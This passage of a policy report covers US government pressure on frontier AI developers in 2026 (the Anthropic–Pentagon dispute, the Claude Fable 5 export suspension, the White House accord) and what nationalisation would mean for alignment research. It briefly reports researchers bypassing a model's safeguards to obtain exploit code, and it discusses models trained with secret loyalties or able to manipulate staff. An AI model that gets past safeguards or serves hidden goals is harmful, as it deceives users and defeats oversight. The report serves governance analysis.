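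Trump's order of November 2025 made the same comparison for a more modest plan. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI for scientific research. It did not create a centralized project that would absorb or replace the frontier developers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for the government. Anthropic says the Pentagon insisted that September on having Claude for "all lawful uses", and that the company then gave up every restriction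 except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to drop both limits. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was essential to national security and that the company was a danger to it.

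Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. On February 27 he and Trump announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on March 3 Hegseth made the formal finding. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That use is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's finding that the risk was urgent, although no military could easily replace such software in the first days of a war.

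#### The two lawsuits

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because the designations rested on different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had acted to make a public example of the company. She issued a permanent injunction against the designation challenged there, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

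The D.C. Circuit left the other designation in place. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. According to MeriTalk, he also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would behave.

A military has good reason to want predictable software, but some of the evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court relied partly on refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They excused the lack of a fuller hearing beforehand because the Iran war began within days of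 the dispute.

The two rulings also conflict on whether the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. Under the D.C. Circuit's view, officials can exclude a company for refusing their terms even if they also dislike its opinions.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

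Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive branch.

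Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in Anthropic's petition. The accounts may differ because Michael was describing the company's general terms and Anthropic was describing its final offer to the Pentagon.

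### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. It gave agencies until August 1 to design the process (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any plan for mandatory licensing.

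Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models anyway, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9 as versions of the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive,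 according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which knew of no earlier use of export controls like it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including some of its own older and smaller ones. If that is right, the directive kept very little dangerous capability out of foreign hands. But this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company's statement says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

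Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. On June 30 he wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed an export license, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). During the 18 days that the controls were in force, the government operated something close to the licensing system that Trump's order disclaimed.

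#### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, according to DW. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, staff, and "a significant compute allocation".

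This is a rare case in which federal pressure led a developer to shift compute toward safety work, but the work is mostly security testing, and Anthropic did not publish how much compute it allocated. The government might also be able to use such pressure to obtain compute for alignment research.

The directive also made some research harder, because for 18 days Anthropic's foreign researchers needed a license to use the company's strongest models. The loss was probably small, since 18 days is about 5% of a 12-month alignment window and the researchers could still use older models. A similar restriction lasting six months would be much more serious for a developer with many foreign researchers.

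#### Requests to other developers

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Compliance was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had received its directive only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to expect an order if it refused. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Both companies wanted the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a set procedure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets clear technical standards.

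The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that a government willing to restrict models could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. That would cap AI capabilities at home without any threat of foreign sabotage. The June directive would be a poor template for such a ban, because export controls cover foreigners' access. A developer could comply by giving only American employees access to the system and still automate its research, so a ban on automation would need a different legal basis.

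The same newsletter says officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, outside researchers lost a source of information about models while the government got earlier access to them.

### The White House accord and the task forces

On September 29, Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

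The one-page accord commits each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team, then an external auditor, checks that the controls work. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and makes sure the company fixes any problems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. The accord also doesn't require any minimum amount of alignment research, so a company could pass its audit with a very small alignment team.

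The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In American government documents, the new term therefore covers ordinary AI as well as systems far beyond human ability.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open the possibility of its measures later becoming law. Any such law would probably come from the Congress elected in November 2026, which takes office in January 2027.

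#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. In 2025, Trump appointed Ferguson to head the Federal Trade Commission and Kupor to head the Office of Personnel Management.

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The president's science advisers will report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability", the topic closest to alignment. The group will consult consumers,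 religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate corrections, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting. Michael is also one of Anthropic's main opponents in the supply chain dispute. A developer may be less open about its failures if it fears that officials will use the information against it in another case.

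#### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, based on a memorandum from October 13. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, set enforcement priorities and develop guidance on prosecutions. Its main concerns are theft of American technology and misuse of AI by foreign states and criminal groups, according to National Law Review. It will also take over the work of a group the department created in January to challenge state AI laws.

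Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which could slow investigations, according to National Law Review. The memorandum gives developers no new duty to test or align their models, but the department can prosecute companies and individuals under existing law.

#### The first deadlines

Members of the administration's task force met the accord's signatories on December 3, with SpaceX representing the former xAI. The White House then announced deadlines (CNA, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

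The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, if it publishes enough for outsiders to check. There is no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could also meet all of them with weak internal standards, because the White House did not announce what the standards must contain.

### Shares in companies and the case for public ownership

The government's largest experiment with owning part of a technology company is its stake of about 10% in Intel, which it received in place of paying $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. It also obtained the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. Officials oppose that move, and the right discourages Intel from making it.

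A similar stake in a frontier AI developer would be much more expensive. Anthropic went public on November 19 at almost $2 trillion, by the figure in Michael's CNBC interview, so a tenth of the company would have cost about $200 billion, more than 20 times what the government gave for its Intel shares. Officials could offer something other than cash in return for shares, such as land, electricity or loan guarantees. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of federal guarantees for AI infrastructure in November 2025. After criticism, chief executive Sam Altman said the company did not want them and suggested that governments could instead build and own some AI infrastructure themselves.

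Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, supported the Intel deal, arguing that taxpayers who finance a company should share in its profits. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers that receive large subsidies, but less easily to those that have raised most of their money from private investors. Supporters of public ownership could argue instead that a technology that may replace much human work should not enrich only the shareholders of the companies developing it.

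Senator Rand Paul called the Intel stake a step toward socialism. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long opposed government control of AI development. He wants developers to be free to innovate without asking permission, and existing law to deal with most harms. This approach preserves competition and keeps power out of officials' hands, but it depends on harms being small enough to repair afterward, and a loss of control over AI might be too large to repair.

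Public ownership could help or hinder alignment research, depending on what officials wanted from the company and how much voting power came with the shares. A government with a $200 billion stake would lose money whenever safety concerns slowed the company down. But it could also accept lower profits and vote for a larger alignment budget, which private shareholders might reject.

Others argue that the government is more likely to gain control gradually. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this soft nationalization, in which officials add new forms of oversight and influence as AI becomes more important to national security. The 2026 export directive and supply chain designation fit that prediction. But control did not grow steadily. Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after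 18 days, and the accord left enforcement to the companies.

### From advice to ownership

The steps fall on a rough scale, from advice that a company can ignore to ownership by the state.

| Degree of control | Steps so far | What a company would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project | Nothing, since the advice was for Congress |
| Voluntary promise | The 2023 commitments, early access under the June 2026 order, the September 2026 accord | Goodwill and reputation |
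| Request that an order might follow | The limited release of GPT-5.6, incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force | Perhaps its freedom to choose |
| Compulsory reporting | The 2023 order, until January 2025 | Possible fines or prosecution |
| Exclusion from government business | The supply chain risk designation | Defense contracts and work with contractors |
| Control over access to a product | The June 2026 export directive | Possible fines or prosecution |
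| Part ownership | The Intel stake, but none in a frontier AI developer | Perhaps grants or other support |
| Full ownership | None | Control of the company |

The table has no row for the Justice Department task force because the task force coordinates existing powers. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, that action would have belonged near the export directive.

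A measure that ranks higher on the scale doesn't always give the government more control over AI research. The export directive gave officials more power over Fable 5 than owning a tenth of Anthropic's shares would have, but the directive lasted less than three weeks. A passive stake could last for decades without changing how a company trains its models.

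## What a government takeover would do to alignment teams

A government that took over an AI developer would get its chips and model weights, but it couldn't make the alignment researchers stay and work for new managers. Officials would decide which researchers could still see the models and how much computing power they could use. Much would depend on whether the government closely supervised a private company, formed a public–private partnership with it, merged it with its competitors in a centralized project, or seized it outright.

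### Four forms of takeover

Under close supervision, the company still employs the alignment team and its executives still give the orders, but officials can block some of their decisions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for something like this on November 30, 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and startups couldn't.

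The pause could help an alignment team if it had access to the new model during that time. A developer that would otherwise go through four generations of models in a year would need up to 8 to 12 extra months. Only people doing classified work would need security clearances, so few researchers would have a reason to resign, and they could publish about as much as before. The company would still allocate the computing power, and commercial pressure could keep the alignment team's share low. Either the company or the regulator could stop a training run.

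A partnership would give the government a say in the work itself. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke favorably in June 2026 of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". Belfield proposes a larger partnership that would include American allies and train frontier models at heavily secured sites. It would start with a pilot project, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

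A government takeover would probably split the alignment team. Researchers with clearances would study the newest models at the secure site, while their colleagues worked on older ones. Noncitizens generally can't get a clearance, although an agency can sometimes give limited access to a foreigner with rare skills. That could keep many researchers away from the newest models. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about as many leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China as in the United States, though some had since become citizens. Officials would have to approve papers about the newest models, and contracts would determine how much computing power alignment research received. The company might still be able to stop a training run, but doing so could make it miss a government deadline.

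Futurism reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. In a merged project, a government-appointed director would give orders to researchers from formerly competing companies. Nearly everyone would need a security clearance, most results would be secret, and one office would allocate all the computing power. The president could stop every American frontier training run with a single order, but a researcher who disagreed with the director could no longer move to another American frontier developer.

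Outright seizure would almost certainly require a new law, but it has supporters, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The new managers could discard the company's safety promises, including any commitment to stop training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. They would also control publication and computing power. Alignment researchers would have no formal way to stop a training run unless the government gave them one, and of all the staff they would have the most reason to resign.

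A government could also take control in stages. Google's AI laboratory is so closely tied to its other businesses that taking it over would be expensive and disruptive. Officials could instead use soft nationalization, requiring security clearances one year and a seat on the board the next. In a thought experiment by jhallard, government pressure on a developer scares off investors, and the government then rescues the company in return for more control. An alignment team could lose its independence this way even if the company's owner stayed the same.

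### The case for a takeover

A single American project would have no American competitor to race against. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, says this would reduce racing, but probably not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. A merger would also remove competition that can improve safety, since rival companies look for faults in each other's models and publish alignment research to appear more responsible.

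The government could also protect the models better. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep powerful states from stealing model weights without government help. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, but Forethought points out that it would be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it sooner and with more resources. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, which weakens the security argument for a merger.

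The best argument for a single government project is that it could make AI development easier to stop. Barnett and Scher note that a domestic halt would be simpler to arrange with fewer developers. A single project could also set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without the risk that a less cautious American company would get ahead. Combining its members' chips might give the project a larger lead over China, and therefore more time to pause later.

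A government project might not use its lead to slow down. Forethought argues that slowing down at the crucial moment could become politically harder if the government had created the project to beat China. China might also merge its own developers, which would reduce the American lead. Bureaucracy could slow the project, but that would help alignment researchers only if it slowed capabilities more than their own work.

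Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, and tentatively guesses that it would be bad.

### What alignment research could lose

Forethought's main reason is the concentration of power. Competing companies have experts who can recognize and expose each other's wrongdoing. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, where someone has trained a model to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Such a model would be aligned with intentions hidden from its users. The government could impose checks on the project, but Forethought thinks the project's leaders could abandon those checks more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

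The project could also lose knowledge that nobody has written down. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody understands and decisions that depend on a few people's judgment. In the thought experiment, the government forces a company to remove its model's refusals. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to give up their shares. Their replacements then have to learn fragile systems while managers reorganize the teams.

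This scenario is invented, and jhallard also gives a reason it could become less realistic. As AI takes over more research, a company that once depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers might instead depend on 15 executives, whom officials know how to pressure. The government might then take control without losing the ability to build frontier models.

Losing staff would still harm alignment research more than capability research. AI agents can keep improving a benchmark score after many people have left, because the score shows whether they are succeeding. Conceptual alignment work depends on people who can recognize a bad argument. If those people leave, the agents may produce as many papers as before, but nobody will know which ones to trust.

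Secrecy would make these errors harder to catch, since outside evaluators would need clearances. Companies had only begun to give evaluators regular access by late 2026, and Zvi, in *AI #195*, described those at OpenAI as "somewhat embedded". A classified project could keep this access by clearing the evaluators, but they might not be able to warn the public about what they found.

The project's purpose could also change. Barnett and Scher analyze a US National Project in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. They list seven ways it could fail:

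- The United States might not have a large enough lead.
- Dangerous capabilities could spread to terrorists or other states.
- Rivals could respond with sabotage or war.
- Hardware or software limits could stop progress.
- The AI could be misaligned.
- Even superintelligence might not provide a decisive strategic advantage.
- The government could misuse its power or be unable to use the AI legitimately.

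Barnett and Scher think central control of AI development would keep the risk of misuse by outsiders low, but they see high risks of losing control of AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule. Only the first of these three is an alignment failure, but trying to prevent some of the other risks could make it more likely. For example, a government worried that its lead is too small might cut testing time. Barnett and Scher warn that a rushed project could fail at alignment even if alignment turned out to be easy. They want any such project to be able to turn into an effort to halt AI development, which would require its leaders to give up power.

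An international project might reduce the concentration of power and admit researchers from more countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea, but Forethought presented most of the series as unfinished work that it didn't plan to continue.

### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government-led AGI project safer, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed or how many supported each recommendation. The seven features she recommends also haven't been tried in an AGI project, so they are best read as an informed proposal.

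Her plan would require technical teams to report dangerous capabilities quickly to the project's leaders, with reports due at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would follow the example of CRITIC, a US intelligence system that cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Researchers could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to try to resolve them. The plan would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking up could help prevent a catastrophe, because it may be impossible to prove a "substantial and specific danger" from AI in advance.

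The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff, or the president, stop a training run. One designated person would carry out staff requests and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before each new stage, such as training a model or using it for research, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed.

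Under board oversight, civilian experts on AI risk would decide whether to allow risky steps, such as resuming training after a pause. Congress would give the board binding authority, and a supermajority of its members would have to approve them. The board would judge technical safety, while elected leaders and other officials would decide how to use the AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse would create separate teams for audit and risk monitoring. The auditors would look for weaknesses in alignment methods and check whether staff followed the rules. The risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. She would not give this job to the project's managers because they might lower their estimates to justify continuing.

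The geopolitics division would track rival projects and plan for crises such as a threatened attack, stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. It too would be separate from the developers, because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. A verification project, probably at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. It could work outside the main project's security barrier, which would allow foreign scientists to take part.

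An automated research plan would specify how much authority AI systems could have and which alignment problems they should work on. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the acceleration so that reviewers can keep up.

These features address several dangers of a merged project. The dissent channel and the independent board could replace some of the outside criticism that secrecy removed. But the project would still decide who got inside the security barrier, and Hastings-Woodhouse's study does not cover the broader problem of concentrated power. She also admits that researchers may not be able to produce convincing safety evidence for very advanced models in time. If they can't, the project would have to stop, and the president and Congress would have to accept the delay even though they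 had created the project to win a race.

### Scientists in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project suggests that a government can recruit scientists for urgent secret work without giving them much influence over how the work is used. Scientists who were hard to replace could influence their working conditions, though. The Army first planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos, its bomb laboratory, military officers, but it postponed the plan after the physicists I. I. Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and never carried it out.

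Citizenship wasn't an absolute barrier to working on the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when his team started the first nuclear reactor and the United States was at war with Italy. The project also admitted a British mission. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of that mission, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, a native-born American. An AI project could admit foreign alignment researchers if officials accepted some risk, and excluding them wouldn't keep out every spy.

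Few scientists left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. By late 1944, it was clear that Germany wasn't close to building a bomb, which removed the original reason for the race. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to finish the work, and others hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. If alignment researchers behaved the same way, a national project might keep most of its staff even after its original purpose was gone.

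Scientists had much less success in changing how the government used the bomb. In 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of leading officials and advisers, considered the question with advice from a panel of four physicists. The Franck Report, by scientists in Chicago, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The panel disagreed and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition to President Truman, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. The physicists on the panel weren't full members of the committee, and nobody had to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on this history when she asks for a board with binding powers.

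#### The Atomic Energy Commission

After World War II, scientists helped persuade Congress to put nuclear research under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. In 1954, the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. The Department of Energy vacated that decision in 2022.

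Civilian control therefore didn't protect a prominent critic. An alignment researcher in a classified AI project would face a similar danger, because without a clearance they couldn't do the work or see the evidence behind a warning. Anonymous dissent would help, but managers of a small team might guess who had complained.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at its Livermore laboratory, argued in 1969 that the commission's radiation limits were too lax, and both later complained of retaliation. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government AI project would have the same conflict of interest if the office building AGI also decided whether it was safe.

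### The railroad takeover of 1917

The US government has also taken over an entire industry and kept it running. In December 1917, President Wilson took control of most American railroads because competing companies couldn't move enough freight for the First World War. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as one system, pooled freight cars, used more direct routes and raised wages. Most workers kept their jobs. Congress guaranteed the owners compensation based on earlier profits, and the companies got their railroads back in March 1920.

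The government takeover of the railroads is a favorable precedent for merging competing AI developers, but railroad officials could measure whether freight was moving. The director of an AI project could easily see that thousands of agents were working on alignment and miss a decline in the quality of their results. Alignment researchers could also leave more easily than railroad workers if the government seized only one company. jhallard notes that California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so much of the lost knowledge could go to another American developer. If the government merged the whole industry, people who left would probably go to universities or nonprofits, or abroad.

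### How AI researchers have reacted

Private ownership doesn't guarantee a stable alignment team. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become less important than products. He soon joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded after an earlier disagreement about safety. His knowledge stayed in the field because another frontier developer could hire him.

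The 2026 employee letters show that many researchers care about the purpose of their work, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. In February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's limits on military use, and *Pacing the Frontier* followed later in the year. According to Axios reporting republished by Ya Libnan, by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new models.

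Alignment researchers wouldn't necessarily oppose a government takeover. A project that paused training and gave them more computing power might attract people who had been trying to slow their own companies down. Some of the same people would probably leave if the government took over to remove a model's safeguards or beat China sooner. The government's stated aim could therefore affect the alignment team more than the legal form of the takeover.

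### Two takeovers in numbers

The baseline has 100 units of AI research labor a month and yields 60 units of usable alignment work over 12 months. For a merger, the 100 units represent the combined labor of the companies involved, since merging them doesn't create new chips.

Suppose the government seizes the companies and alignment work stops for three months while officials reorganize the teams and process clearances. If the alignment team had 40 reviewers, 12 couldn't get clearances and 7 resigned, the remaining 21 would each have to check almost twice as much work. Let the sound fraction fall from 0.5 to 0.3 while alignment's share stays at a tenth. The total is

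9 × 100 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 27 units

This is less than half the baseline. If the government then paused capability research, the project would need 20 working months at this rate to produce 60 units.

A better-run takeover could still lose three months, but officials might raise alignment's share to 30% and keep enough reviewers for a sound fraction of 0.4. The total would then be

9 × 100 × 0.30 × 0.4 = 108 units

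Most of this gain comes from alignment's share of the labor. With a sound fraction of 0.4, the project would match the baseline if that share were about 17%. A 30% share would yield 72 units even if the interruption lasted six months, which is plausible because a top secret clearance often takes longer. But if officials cut the share to 5% to speed up capability research, nine months of work would yield only 18 units.

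The government could reduce these losses by preparing before a takeover. Barnett and Scher suggest strengthening the companies' safety teams now and working out how a national project could keep them. They also want detailed research plans ready for automated researchers to follow. If such plans cut the interruption in the first case from three months to one, the total would rise from 27 to 33 units. Keeping enough reviewers to raise the sound fraction from 0.3 to 0.4 would bring the total to 36 units, even with a three-month interruption.

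## How a crisis would move AI labor to military and cyber work

A government can use a developer's AI without owning or managing the company. In a military crisis, officials could ask or order the developer to provide computing power, and the developer could reassign its AI agents the same day. Alignment research could lose months of AI labor this way even if the company kept every researcher and the crisis soon ended.

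### Why AI labor moves faster than people

An AI agent needs only new instructions to change fields if its model's training already covered the new field, while a physicist who switches from atomic nuclei to radar has to learn the subject, join a new team and often move to another city. The same agent could test an alignment method in the morning and look for flaws in a power company's software in the afternoon, using the same weights and chips. Engineers can also save an unfinished training run and, usually within hours, use its chips to run finished models.

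The people, data, secure facilities and tests that military work requires take longer to arrange. OpenAI announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). OpenAI later planned a July launch (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026), but the service opened on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency help test a model's security before it can join the platform (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026).

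Moving AI to classified work is harder still. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael as saying that he couldn't easily "turn on a few other models" when the dispute with Anthropic began, because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work. The model also needs data, and in 2024 US Central Command's version of the Maven targeting system drew on 179 sources.

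The Pentagon wants to shorten these delays. Its January 9 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) calls for new models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. Officials who refuse to share data have seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and staff are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. They are also told to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment and may not be using the word in its technical sense, but either way the instruction favors speed over testing.

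In a crisis, AI labor would probably go first to the cyber defense of civilian systems. Much of the software is public or belongs to companies that can share it, so agents could start work in the AI developer's data centers while the military was still getting staff security clearances and testing models for classified networks.

### From a cyberattack to a new allocation

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of the US power grid, and officials suspect a rival state. They ask the leading AI developers to help find and repair the flaws before the attackers strike again. The developers probably agree on the first day, partly because they want to help and partly because the government could order them to if they refused. Their executives move thousands of AI agents to the task and give power companies access to the developers' strongest cyber models.

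AI developers already had some experience with cyber defense work in 2026. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos 5 for this purpose, and OpenAI had worked with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to help cyber defenders. In the final round of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, competing teams' automated systems found 54 planted software flaws and repaired 43 of them.

Over the next few weeks, officials might issue priority orders. Military planners would ask for models on classified networks, and the developer would need people to adapt and test them. Alignment researchers know a lot about how the models fail, so managers would probably ask some of them to help. The AI agents still working on alignment would then have fewer people checking their results.

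After a few months, the emergency allocation could become hard to reverse. Chips can return to research in hours, but officers who have built their plans around a model won't want to lose it. According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, it was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months.

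#### Who loses computing power first

Executives and officials would decide who gave up chips, and there is little evidence about how they would choose. Free users would be easier to cut than paying customers, who have contracts and bring in revenue. Capability research would have powerful defenders, because officials would want the next model before their rival. Alignment research has no paying customers, and its benefits may come only after the crisis. OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence struggled to get its promised computing power even in peacetime.

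In a hypothetical allocation, military and cyber work takes 30% of a developer's chips, and managers try to protect revenue and development of the next model.

| Use of the chips | Before the crisis | During the crisis | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 38 | 24% |
| Capability research | 45 | 30 | 33% |
| Alignment research | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| Military and cyber work | 0 | 30 | None |

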